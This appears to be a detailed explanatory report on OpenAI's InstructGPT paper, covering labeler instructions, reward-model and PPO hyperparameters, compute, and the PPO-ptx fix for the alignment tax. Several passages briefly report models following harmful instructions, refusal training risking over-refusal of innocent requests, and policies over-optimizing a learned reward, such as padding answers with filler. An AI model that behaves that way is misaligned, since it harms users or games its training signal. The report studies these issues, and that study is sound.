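Suppose a user asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One answer is clear and friendly but gets the year wrong by one, while another is entirely accurate but uses words a six-year-old would not understand. The friendly answer meets all three conditions because it is much more helpful for this user, its error is small, and the stakes are low, so the labeler should rank it first.

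Now suppose a parent asks how often a six-year-old can take a fever medicine. One answer is clear but gives an interval slightly too short, and the other is accurate but full of medical terms. The balance of clarity and accuracy is about the same as before, but the exception does not apply to medical advice, so the labeler should rank the accurate answer first.

If two answers are about equally helpful but have different faults, labelers should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, or mark a tie if they can't tell. For borderline cases, the instructions suggest that labelers ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Labelers must still decide for themselves what counts as "slightly" less truthful or "much" more helpful.

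OpenAI links to only two sets of instructions in its GitHub repository, one for these evaluations and one for rating toxic text. The toxicity instructions also appear in full in the appendix. They tell labelers to rate continuity, or how naturally an answer continues the text before it, from 0 to 2, but then define the scale with examples at 1, 4 and 7. Anyone who wanted to repeat the ratings would have to guess which scale the labelers used.

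### The instructions behind the training data

The researchers told labelers producing training data to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. Labelers following that instruction might well have ranked the clear answer about fever medicine first. OpenAI did not release the training instructions, which may have made an exception for medical questions.

The researchers explain the difference by saying that they care most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but training for them would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request. They thought customers would probably need to be able to adjust what a model refuses, because different products carry different risks. They also worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocent requests. They left these problems for later work.

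The choice contributed to what Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps the models' greatest limitation, that they usually follow instructions even when this could cause harm. The models were doing roughly what labelers had been told to reward, though someone who had read only the evaluation instructions might think the training had failed. The choice also means that the judges behind InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 applied different priorities from those used to label its training data.

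The researchers revised the training instructions throughout the project as they gave labelers feedback, changed the flags, corrected confusing passages, and got a better idea of what they wanted to measure, so there was no single version to release. They do not date the changes or report how much data they collected under each version. Early and late labels could therefore reflect somewhat different standards. If so, the reward model would have learned a mixture of them.

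Readers cannot, for example, trace the cause of InstructGPT's tendency to hedge. The researchers partly blame an instruction to reward epistemic humility, but the printed excerpt does not include it and even contains a warning against answering "It's not totally clear" when a question rests on a false premise. The instruction could have come from the longer evaluation document, the training instructions or a conversation with the researchers. Without knowing its wording, outsiders cannot tell whether labelers applied it too strongly or the reward model exaggerated a mild preference.

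The published instructions are for judging answers. Labelers also used written guidance to write demonstrations, but the researchers did not publish it, so readers don't know what they told labelers about length, tone, or looking up facts.

### The chat room and the missing figures on pay

Besides giving labelers written instructions, the researchers trained them during onboarding and answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They kept the team small partly to make it easier to communicate closely with people doing the job full time.

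The chat room probably did much to settle what the instructions meant in practice. If a labeler asked whether a wrong date counts as a slight error, the answer could guide everyone who read it on similar prompts afterward. Ouyang and colleagues disclose that these exchanges took place but do not quote or summarize any. The main text of the conference version omits both the chat room and the priority on helpfulness during training.

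The researchers also omit hourly pay, total hours and total cost, and they confirm in their conference checklist that they did not report wages. About 40 people working full time would put in around 1,600 hours a week, but the researchers do not say how many weeks the work lasted or whether everyone worked at once. In the labeler survey, 17 of 19 respondents thought the pay was fair, but this is little help in estimating the amount, since a fair wage in Bangladesh could be much lower than one in the United States.

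The researchers argue that spending more on alignment is a better investment than training larger models, because collecting their data and training their models cost a fraction of what training GPT-3 did. They give figures for the computing power but none for the labor, which weakens the argument because readers can check only the computing part of the comparison.

Later interviews with labelers do not establish what they earned on InstructGPT. Alexej Savreux, whom the researchers thank in the acknowledgements, discussed hourly pay with NBC News in May 2023. By then OpenAI was also using contractors to improve ChatGPT, so his comments may have been about that work. One person's pay would also be a poor guide to what a team spread across at least ten countries earned.

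### What OpenAI published later

OpenAI has since released more of its guidance, though for later models. It published the part of its reviewer guidelines on political and controversial topics alongside *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), a blog post about ChatGPT. "Reviewers" was the company's term at the time for the people who rated its models' answers. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported that the guidelines were dated July 2022 and that OpenAI had updated them that December, after launching ChatGPT.

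The guidelines are much more specific about difficult requests than the InstructGPT excerpt. Under them, according to Kopytoff, ChatGPT should decline to produce content that promotes hate or glorifies violence. It may give an argument for using more fossil fuels, but it should not argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice. It should instead describe the arguments made by historical people and movements. By the end of 2022, OpenAI was therefore giving reviewers rules about refusals, which the InstructGPT researchers had put off writing. Their paper had come out in March, so these guidelines are too late to be the missing training instructions.

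The 2023 post also suggests that OpenAI kept working closely with its labelers. The company met weekly with reviewers to answer questions and clarify its guidance. It wrote that it could not predict every request, so it outlined a few categories for reviewers to apply. If the InstructGPT team worked similarly, even its complete written instructions would omit much of what labelers learned. OpenAI also said it was working on sharing aggregate demographic information about its reviewers, which would have extended the disclosure it made with the 2022 survey.

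In May 2024, OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers working on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Model Spec includes worked cases, which the InstructGPT paper does not provide for training. For example, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should help a shop owner who asks which methods to look out for. By March 2026, OpenAI was saying that the Model Spec also contained public commitments about its intentions in training.

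*OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, an Interconnects commentary on the first draft of the Model Spec, points out that people can now better judge whether a strange behavior in ChatGPT is intended or a side effect. Users of InstructGPT had no comparable document for its hedging or its willingness to follow harmful instructions, and the Model Spec does not provide one retroactively. OpenAI wrote that the Spec drew partly on documentation the company was already using, but did not identify or date those documents, so readers cannot tell which of the Spec's rules, if any, go back to the instructions that InstructGPT's labelers followed.

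## Model sizes and training settings: what was stated and what was missing

OpenAI disclosed much more about InstructGPT's training settings than about its data or labeling instructions. In their appendices, Ouyang and colleagues give learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths for almost every stage, and they report many experiments that failed or made little difference. Most of the gaps are in the reinforcement learning stage, where the omissions include InstructGPT's final learning rate.

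### Settings that apply throughout

All three sizes of InstructGPT (1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters) use GPT-3's architecture. So does the reward model, except that its last layer outputs a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token. The models can handle about 2,000 tokens at once, and the researchers limited prompts and answers to about 1,000 each.

Training consists of many small updates. The training program runs a batch of examples through the model, calculates how a change in each parameter would affect the error (the gradient), and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The learning rate controls how large these adjustments are. The researchers used Adam, a standard update rule, with its two main constants set to 0.9 and 0.95. The settings below depend on the size of the model. (9.65e-6 means 0.00000965.)

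| Setting | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT learning rate | 9.65e-6 | 9.65e-6 | 5.03e-6 |
| SFT batch size | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Learning rate for the model that PPO starts from | 5e-6 | 1.04e-5 | 2.45e-6 |
| Batch size for the model that PPO starts from | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Learning rate of PPO's value function | 9e-6 | 9e-6 | 5e-6 |
| Learning rate of the policy in PPO | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

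### Supervised fine-tuning

The researchers trained the SFT models on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, or about 6,400 updates for the two smaller models and 25,000 for the 175B model. The learning rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its starting value. They also used dropout of 0.2, which randomly sets a fifth of certain values inside the model to zero during training to discourage memorization.

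The SFT models were trained for 16 epochs, although they began overfitting after the first, getting worse at predicting demonstrations they had not trained on. The researchers found that the reward model's scores and labelers' preferences kept improving with more epochs, so they chose the final SFT models by reward-model score. Engineers usually stop training when overfitting begins, so without this disclosure, a team would probably have stopped far too early.

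The researchers chose the learning rates by trying seven values for each smaller model and five for the 175B model. They did not report the range they searched.

### The reward model

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. Ouyang and colleagues give its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, as a formula:

loss(θ) = −1/(K(K − 1)/2) × E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

- x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeler preferred, and y_l is the other answer.
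- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for an answer, which depends on the model's parameters, θ.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the labeler prefers y_w.
- The negative logarithm of this probability is close to zero if the model confidently predicted the labeler's choice, and large if it confidently predicted the opposite.
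- E is an average over the comparisons in the dataset.
- K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs in the ranking. Dividing by it stops a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is σ(1) ≈ 73%, and the loss for this pair is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31.

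The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The researchers therefore shifted the scores before reinforcement learning so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. An answer with a positive score is one that scored higher than the average human demonstration.

The researchers at first shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model effectively trained on it eight times. Putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same update solved the problem. It also saved computing power, because the model could process each answer once and reuse the score in every pair.

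OpenAI trained the final reward model for one epoch, lowering the learning rate from 9e-6 to a tenth of that value on a cosine schedule. Each batch had 64 prompts with up to 36 pairs of responses each, for a maximum of 2,304 pairs. With 33,207 prompts, training took about 519 updates. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for more than one epoch quickly made the model worse on new data.

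The two versions of the paper are less clear about which model the reward model started from. In the preprint's main text, the researchers write that they started from the SFT model. In both appendices, they write that the final reward model started from a 6B GPT-3 fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mostly for question answering. They explain that this was "mostly for historical reasons" and that starting from GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results. The appendices' account is more specific, so it is probably right, and the discrepancy should matter little to anyone copying the method.

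OpenAI used the same 6B reward model to train policies of all three sizes. A 175B reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but its training was less stable, a particular problem because PPO needs a second model that starts as a copy of the reward model. Running both models at 175B would also have required much more computing power. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models produced equally strong policies.

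### A separate starting point for PPO

The researchers started reinforcement learning from a second set of models, not the 16-epoch SFT models. They trained this second set from GPT-3 on the demonstrations for two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. They also tried one epoch, and 0% and 50% pretraining text. Labelers rated the results with 10% highest, but the researchers concluded that PPO was not very sensitive to these choices.

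InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the SFT model compares two finished models, because the SFT model in that comparison was the one trained for 16 epochs. Reinforcement learning started from a different model, so the figure does not measure how much the training improved its starting point.

The separate starting point also matters for the KL penalty, which needs a reference model. The preprint identifies this as the two-epoch model. The conference supplement refers only to "the SFT models", which a reader could easily take to mean the 16-epoch ones. The preprint's version makes more sense, since the policy then starts as an exact copy of its reference, with no penalty.

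### How a PPO iteration works

One episode of PPO is one prompt, one answer and one reward. Each iteration uses 512 episodes and has four steps:

1. The policy answers 512 prompts. It samples at temperature 1, which means that it picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it.
2. The reward model scores each complete answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. The value function, another 6B model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The program uses these estimates to calculate each token's advantage, which is positive if things turned out better than expected after that token.
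4. The program randomly divides the episodes into eight minibatches of 64. It updates the policy after each one, making tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The clip ratio of 0.2 limits how much the policy can change in one iteration. Once a token with a positive advantage is 20% more likely than it was when the policy generated the answer, raising its probability further does not improve the training objective.

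The value function starts as a copy of the reward model. The implementation chapter of the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits InstructGPT with making this the standard, but OpenAI had already done the same in its summarization project, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

### The reward and its KL penalty

The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is:

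R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π_RL(y | x) is the probability of the answer under the current policy, and π_SFT(y | x) is its probability under the reference model. The KL coefficient β, which sets the strength of the penalty, is 0.02. For InstructGPT itself, the researchers added another term with a weight of 27.8 to the training objective to keep the model good at predicting pretraining text.

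Suppose the policy writes a 50-token explanation of the moon landing, and the reward model scores it at 1.5. On average, the policy makes each token 1.2 times as likely as the reference model does. The log ratio for the whole answer is 50 × log 1.2 = 9.1, so the penalty is 0.02 × 9.1 = 0.18 and the reward is 1.5 − 0.18 = 1.32.

Suppose the policy learns to add cheerful filler. The new answer is 60 tokens long and scores 1.9, but each token is on average twice as likely as under the reference model. The penalty is 0.02 × 60 × log 2 = 0.83, which leaves a reward of 1.07. The filler raised the score by 0.4 but lowered the reward, so PPO would favor the plain answer, though it would favor the filler if β were zero.

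### The length of the run

The researchers trained every policy for 256,000 episodes, which gives the following totals:

- 256,000 / 512 = 500 iterations
- 500 × 8 = 4,000 minibatch updates
- 256,000 / 31,144 = about 8 answers to each prompt

OpenAI's 2020 summarization models trained for much longer than InstructGPT. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports 1 million episodes and four passes over each batch of answers, while InstructGPT made one pass. InstructGPT's learning rate rose from a tenth of its peak over the first 10 iterations and then stayed constant.

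The researchers also averaged the policy's parameters over time, with a decay rate of 0.992. At each step, the average keeps 99.2% of its old value and takes 0.8% from the newest parameters, so it mainly reflects the last 125 steps or so. They do not say whether a step is one iteration or one minibatch update. The average would cover about a quarter of the run if a step is an iteration, but only about 16 iterations if it is a minibatch update.

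### Experiments that failed or made little difference

Ouyang and colleagues published more about how they tuned their training settings than many teams would. For the 1.3B and 6B policies, they tried learning rates from 2.55e-6 to 2.55e-5, with and without pretraining text. Without pretraining text, every run with a learning rate above 8.05e-6 diverged, meaning that training broke down. Runs with pretraining text were less sensitive to the learning rate. For the 175B policy, they had only enough computing power to try two learning rates, 2.55e-6 and 3.74e-6.

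OpenAI also varied the KL coefficient. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with a coefficient of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. OpenAI had already used 0.02 for most of the runs in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), where the researchers describe the choice as ad hoc, made to keep the policy's drift within a range that seemed reasonable to them. The InstructGPT results give that choice some support.

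A later OpenAI experiment suggests that the best KL coefficient depends on how long training lasts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as a stand-in for human labelers and trained policies against smaller reward models that imitated it. It found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. For the same amount of drift from the starting model, a policy trained with the penalty was no better than one trained without it. The paper cautions that this result could depend on its other settings. If the result holds for InstructGPT, a coefficient of 0 may have done badly partly because 256,000 episodes was too long for a run without a penalty.

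The researchers tested five batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 on the 1.3B model, and 512 did best in human evaluations. At that batch size, they tried minibatches of 8, 16, 32 and 64. A minibatch of 32 was slightly better than 64, but they used 64 for the final models because it made better use of the GPUs. Training for more than 256,000 episodes did not help the 1.3B model. They ran most of these tests only at that size, so they assumed the results would carry over to a model more than 100 times larger.

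### What is missing

The most important missing setting is the policy's final learning rate. The researchers write that they picked the models with the highest labeler ratings, and they chart the ratings at each learning rate, but they never state the values they chose. A careful reader could estimate those values from the chart, and for the 175B policy there are only two candidates.

Substituting a learning rate from OpenAI's earlier work for the missing value could make training diverge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used 1.5e-5 for its 1.3B policy, nearly twice the level above which InstructGPT's runs without pretraining text diverged.

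The researchers also omit λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1 that PPO uses to calculate advantages. At each token, the program compares the value function's estimate with the next estimate plus any reward received in between. The difference, δ, is a kind of surprise. The advantage of token t adds up the surprises from that point on:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

The full formula also has a discount factor, which the researchers say they did not apply. A surprise 50 tokens later counts in full if λ is 1, but for only about 8% (0.95^50) if λ is 0.95. Since the reward model's score arrives at the end of the answer, λ affects how much credit the early tokens get directly from it. OpenAI used 0.95 for its summarization models. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which presents a system for testing such methods with simulated feedback, and *VinePPO* (2024), which is about assigning credit to individual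 steps, both report using 1. Either value would be a reasonable guess for InstructGPT.

Later papers on PPO list several other settings that are absent from both versions of the InstructGPT paper:

- **Advantage normalization.** Many programs rescale the advantages to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The group of episodes over which they do this can matter, as the team behind *AlpacaFarm* found when small minibatches made training unstable.
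- **Gradient clipping.** This caps the size of any single update. *VinePPO* lists a maximum gradient norm of 1.0.
- **Weight decay.** This steadily shrinks the parameters during training. The same paper lists it as 0.
- **Value clipping.** This limits how fast the value function's estimates can change. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) gives a limit of 0.2.

That last paper also lists a value-loss weight of 0.1, which balances the value function's error against the policy's. The InstructGPT paper gives no such weight, but its training may not have needed one. The value function was a separate model with its own learning rate, and Gao and colleagues point out that Adam's updates do not depend on the overall scale of the loss. The weight matters much more when the policy and value function share parameters.

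The descriptions of the earlier stages have smaller gaps. The researchers do not say whether they trained the SFT models to predict only the demonstrations or the prompts as well. The median labeler-written prompt is 18 times as long as its demonstration, so this choice could greatly change how much the training emphasizes the demonstrations. They also do not say how they initialized the reward model's new output layer, or whether they trained several reward models and kept the best. In the summarization project, OpenAI's researchers found that initialization and data order both affected the results, so they trained 3 to 10 versions and chose one.

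It is also unclear exactly which GPT-3 models OpenAI started from. OpenAI writes in the preprint that it used the models from the GPT-3 paper, but Brown and colleagues list a 6.7B model and no 6B model. The most likely explanation is that the two teams counted parameters differently. Based on its published dimensions, the 6.7B model has about 6.4 billion parameters in its main layers, and the rest are mostly in the table that converts tokens into numbers. Counting only the main layers gives 1.2 billion for the 1.3B model, the same size Gao and colleagues report for their smaller policy. Even if this explanation is right, the size does not identify which saved version of a model OpenAI used.

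### Whether OpenAI withheld the hyperparameters

OpenAI published most of InstructGPT's hyperparameters, so saying that it withheld the full set is literally true but misleading. The settings for supervised fine-tuning and the reward model are nearly complete. For PPO, OpenAI gave the number of episodes, batch and minibatch sizes, clip ratio, KL coefficient, sampling temperature, value-function learning rates and averaging rate. The most serious omission is the policy's learning rate, though OpenAI did publish the range it searched.

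In both versions of the paper, the main text gives the number of SFT epochs and the dropout rate but no learning rates or batch sizes for any stage. Readers who stopped there may have reasonably, but mistakenly, concluded that OpenAI withheld those settings.

There is also no evidence that the InstructGPT team decided to hide anything, as "withheld" suggests. Gao and colleagues mention that they mostly used default settings for PPO. If the InstructGPT team did the same, they may not have thought to list values they never changed. But they did overstate what they had disclosed when they answered yes on the conference's checklist to whether they had specified all the training details.

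### How much computing power it took

Ouyang and colleagues report that training the 175B SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the 175B PPO-ptx model 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 calculations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 calculations. Together, the two InstructGPT models took about 1.8% as much compute to train as GPT-3. The researchers do not give the type or number of GPUs they used, so readers cannot convert these figures into training time or cost.

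The InstructGPT paper does not state whether its compute figures include the learning-rate searches and discarded runs. Its wording refers to training a single model, which suggests they do not, and a rough calculation supports this. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations for GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, or about 6 per parameter per token.

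PPO-ptx used eight pretraining examples for every episode, or about 2 million in total. If each was 2,048 tokens long, training a 175B model on them would take about 51 petaflop/s-days. Generating the answers and training on them would add about 11, bringing the total close to the reported 60, so the reported figure could not include a second full run.

It is less clear how many runs the SFT figure covers. If the program padded every example to 2,048 tokens, one run would take about 5.1 petaflop/s-days, close to the reported 4.9. If it processed only the actual text, one run would take about 1.1 petaflop/s-days, and the reported figure could cover several runs. A single padded run seems more likely because OpenAI padded its inputs to a fixed length in the summarization project.

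The total computing power used was therefore higher than the published figure. The researchers tried five learning rates for the 175B SFT model and two for the 175B policy. If all of these were full runs, they would have taken about 145 petaflop/s-days. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN and T0 for comparison could have added roughly another 100. The sum would still be only about 7% of the figure for GPT-3, which also covers only one run. The researchers' argument that fine-tuning took little computing power compared with pretraining is still correct, although the experiments leading to the final models probably took several times as much as the models themselves.

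## Mixing pretraining gradients into PPO

PPO made the model's answers better for customers but lowered its scores on several standard language tests. To limit the drop in scores, the researchers kept training the policy on ordinary text during PPO. They reported how much text they used, how heavily they weighted it, and the experiments behind both choices, but they did not release the text.

### The alignment tax

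Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, meaning the ability a model loses when developers train it to do what people want. They worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to keep using unaligned models that were better at some tasks.

Three of the tests with large losses were:

- **SQuADv2**, which asks questions about a passage. If the passage does not contain the answer, the model should reply "Not in background".
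- **DROP**, which asks questions that require counting, comparing or calculating, such as which age group in a city is the second largest.
- **French to English**, a set of 1,500 sentences to translate.

The researchers ran each test with few-shot prompts, which include solved examples such as 15 translated sentences, and with zero-shot prompts, which include none. With plain PPO, the 175B model's few-shot score was roughly a fifth to a third lower than GPT-3's on each of the three tests.

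PPO made the model worse at some tasks but better at RTE, where the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a passage. Zero-shot accuracy on RTE rose from 56% to 70%.

### The added term

The fix adds a second term to the quantity that training maximizes:

objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π_RL(x)]

The first term is the usual PPO reward, with its KL penalty. In the second term, x is a piece of pretraining text instead of a customer's prompt, and log π_RL(x) is the log of the probability that the policy assigns to it. This term rises as the policy predicts the text better, so maximizing it is the same objective as in GPT-3's original training. The coefficient γ sets the second term's weight. The researchers used 27.8 for PPO-ptx and 0 for the models they call "PPO".

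Suppose the policy gets slightly worse at translating French while learning to explain moon landings. Few customers ask for translations, so its average reward hardly changes. But it also gets worse at predicting web pages that contain French sentences with English versions, so the second term falls, and training pushes the policy back toward its earlier ability.

One update works as follows:

1. The program computes the PPO gradient from a minibatch of 64 answers.
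2. It computes the ordinary next-token gradient on a set of pretraining texts. With eight texts per answer, this would be 512.
3. It multiplies the pretraining gradient by 27.8 and adds both gradients together in memory.
4. It uses the sum to adjust the policy's parameters once.

If each of the roughly 2 million pretraining texts used in the run was 2,048 tokens long, together they contained about 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the number GPT-3 trained on.

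The coefficient of 27.8 is of limited use to outsiders because the researchers do not say whether they summed or averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each pretraining text, or how they averaged the PPO term. The log probability of a text is the sum, but many training programs use the average instead. For a 2,048-token text, the sum is 2,048 times as large. A team that copied the number into its own program could therefore get a very different balance between the two gradients, and would have to tune the coefficient again.

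### How much ability the fix recovered

These are the 175B results. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of PPO's loss that PPO-ptx recovered.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
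| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |

PPO-ptx recovered most of the lost performance on every test except zero-shot DROP, where it recovered little. The SFT model, which had no PPO training, scored only 15.79 on that test. Most of the drop in the DROP score may therefore come from training on demonstrations, although PPO started from a different supervised model whose scores the researchers do not report.

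A change in style may also account for part of the loss on DROP. DROP's metric, F1, penalizes extra words as well as missing ones. If the reference answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", only 3 of its 12 words match, so counting every word, this correct answer would get an F1 of 40 out of 100. Demonstrations may have taught the models to answer in full sentences, while solved examples in the prompt show them that a short answer is enough. This would explain why the SFT model scored 35.85 on few-shot DROP, slightly above GPT-3. Readers can check this in the outputs OpenAI released on GitHub, which cover the tests on which models write their own answers.

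On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description, the 175B PPO-ptx model reached 82.0% few-shot accuracy, compared with 79.1% for GPT-3. But adding pretraining text undid some of the improvement in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, plain PPO raised the 1.3B model's share of true answers from 31% to 55%, and PPO-ptx brought it back down to 30%. The 175B model fell much less, from 76% with PPO to 71% with PPO-ptx. The researchers acknowledge that pretraining text can make undesirable behavior more likely if the text contains examples of it.

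Labelers' preferences changed little when the researchers added the pretraining text. The larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than plain PPO on prompts that customers had written for ordinary GPT-3.

### How the researchers chose 27.8 and 8

Ouyang and colleagues tried pretraining coefficients from about 1 to 100 on the 1.3B model. Values of 20 or more restored its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. Raising the coefficient also lowered the reward but barely changed labelers' ratings. The researchers report that 27.8 seemed to work well for all three model sizes.

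OpenAI used SQuADv2 and DROP to choose the coefficient on the pretraining gradients, so the final scores on those two tests probably overstate the method's benefit a little. Translation is a fairer test, and the 175B model still trailed GPT-3 on it by about three points few-shot and nearly five zero-shot.

The researchers also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining text. They set γ to zero and raised the KL coefficient as high as 2.0, 100 times its usual value. The 1.3B model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and its reward fell sharply. Measuring the policy's drift from GPT-3 instead of from PPO's starting model gave similar results.

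A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts. The penalty can keep those answers close to the reference model's while the policy changes on other kinds of text. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text.

To choose the amount of text, the researchers held the coefficient constant and varied the number of pretraining examples per episode:

| Pretraining examples per episode | Result |
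|---|---|
| 4 | The policy often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on |
| 8 | Training took twice as long as without the added text |
| 32 | Labelers' ratings were better in preliminary tests, but training took several times as long |

More examples give a less noisy estimate of the pretraining gradient. The researchers chose 8 as a compromise, so they knew a higher number might have produced a better model but considered it too slow.

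The extra text probably accounted for about four-fifths of the computation used to train the 175B policy, yet it only doubled the training time. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023), which presents Microsoft software for running the InstructGPT pipeline, explains why a task's shares of computation and time can differ. In its benchmark, generating answers takes about 20% of the computation but can take much of the time, because the model has to run once for every new token, whereas it can process all the tokens of an existing text together.

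Mixing in pretraining text slowed the decline in benchmark scores but did not stop it. When the researchers trained the 1.3B PPO-ptx model for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual number, it began with higher scores than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP, then fell slightly below GPT-3 on both.

### The text OpenAI kept back

OpenAI did not publish the pretraining examples, and its descriptions of them differ. Ouyang and colleagues write in the preprint that they drew the text at random from GPT-3's training data. OpenAI also calls it original GPT-3 data in its January announcement. The conference supplement mentions only web-scraped text, including Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

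GPT-3's training data also included books and Wikipedia, so readers of the supplement cannot tell whether the mix contained them. Including Wikipedia could affect the results, since SQuADv2 and DROP are both built on Wikipedia passages.

An outside team has to substitute other text. That is probably a smaller obstacle than the missing demonstrations and rankings. The added text only needs to exercise a wide range of the model's abilities, and anyone can download Common Crawl, though not the filtered version OpenAI made for GPT-3. A substitute would still make results harder to compare, because a model could gain or lose ability depending on how well the new text matches its original training data.

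Some researchers have replaced the pretraining text with a different kind of data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps a "PTX" term in its safety training method to prevent forgetting, but computes it on supervised fine-tuning data because the original pretraining data was unavailable. This data helps the model retain its ability to answer instructions, but it covers far less than a sample of the web, so the term may not protect the abilities that InstructGPT's version was meant to preserve.

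### Who used the technique later

In 2023, several teams building on InstructGPT adopted the added term or offered it as an option. Yao and colleagues included it in their software as "Mixture Training", citing InstructGPT's results as the reason. They noted that other recent projects often left it out, and that it required more memory and training time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a study of how to make PPO work reliably, also explored the PPO-ptx objective and restated its formula.

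Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) provided more independent evidence, reporting that the method needed much more pretraining data than PPO data, which fits OpenAI's choice of eight pretraining examples per episode. Too small a coefficient hardly reduced the alignment tax, and too large a one interfered with learning from the reward model. Unlike OpenAI, Alibaba found that the KL penalty was enough to protect scores on common sense and reading comprehension tests, though not on code and math. It limited this finding to the reward model it used.

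The alignment tax may depend on how a company trains its model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, summarizes a 2022 study by Anthropic, which trained models with up to 52 billion parameters on human feedback without mixing in pretraining gradients. The smaller models got worse on standard tests, but the 13B and 52B models improved on nearly all of them. OpenAI's larger 175B PPO model had substantial performance losses, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The two companies also used different base models, human data and tests.

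More recent research suggests that reinforcement learning may need less protection against forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model learns from its own current outputs, not because of the KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning also caused substantially less forgetting when the model generated new training outputs for each pass through the data. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models predicted how much the trained model forgot, regardless of the training method.

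InstructGPT does not fit this pattern well. At 175B, plain PPO did worse than the SFT model in all six test results above. On few-shot SQuADv2, for example, the SFT model scored 65.90 and the PPO model 51.95. But the two models trained on different data, and only PPO optimized a learned reward, so they did not have equal opportunities to drift. The failure of the stronger KL penalty is also hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*, unless some of the performance loss came from the supervised training before PPO.

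Researchers have also looked for ways to reduce the alignment tax without reusing earlier training data. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits how much a model can change during supervised fine-tuning, much as PPO's clipping does during reinforcement learning. In its experiments, this reduced the drop in scores on newer tests such as GSM8K (school math), MMLU (academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

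At least one large model from 2025 appears to have used a version of InstructGPT's method. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a joint reinforcement learning stage with real and synthetic environments. An online summary, *kimi K2*, lists a PTX loss among Moonshot's techniques for preserving pretraining knowledge in that stage. This evidence is second-hand, and one model does not show how common the technique is among companies that do not publish their training objectives.

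*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes the effect of mixing old data into later training, using a simplified model with one "old" and one "new" behavior. If old examples make up 10% of the data in supervised fine-tuning, the best solution keeps the old behavior 10% of the time, whereas training only on new examples can erase it. In reinforcement learning, the target already includes the old behavior, and replaying old examples mainly ensures that enough of them appear in each minibatch. PPO-ptx combines a reward with ordinary prediction of old text, so its added term works more like the supervised case.

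## What OpenAI said elsewhere about code, data and the deployed models

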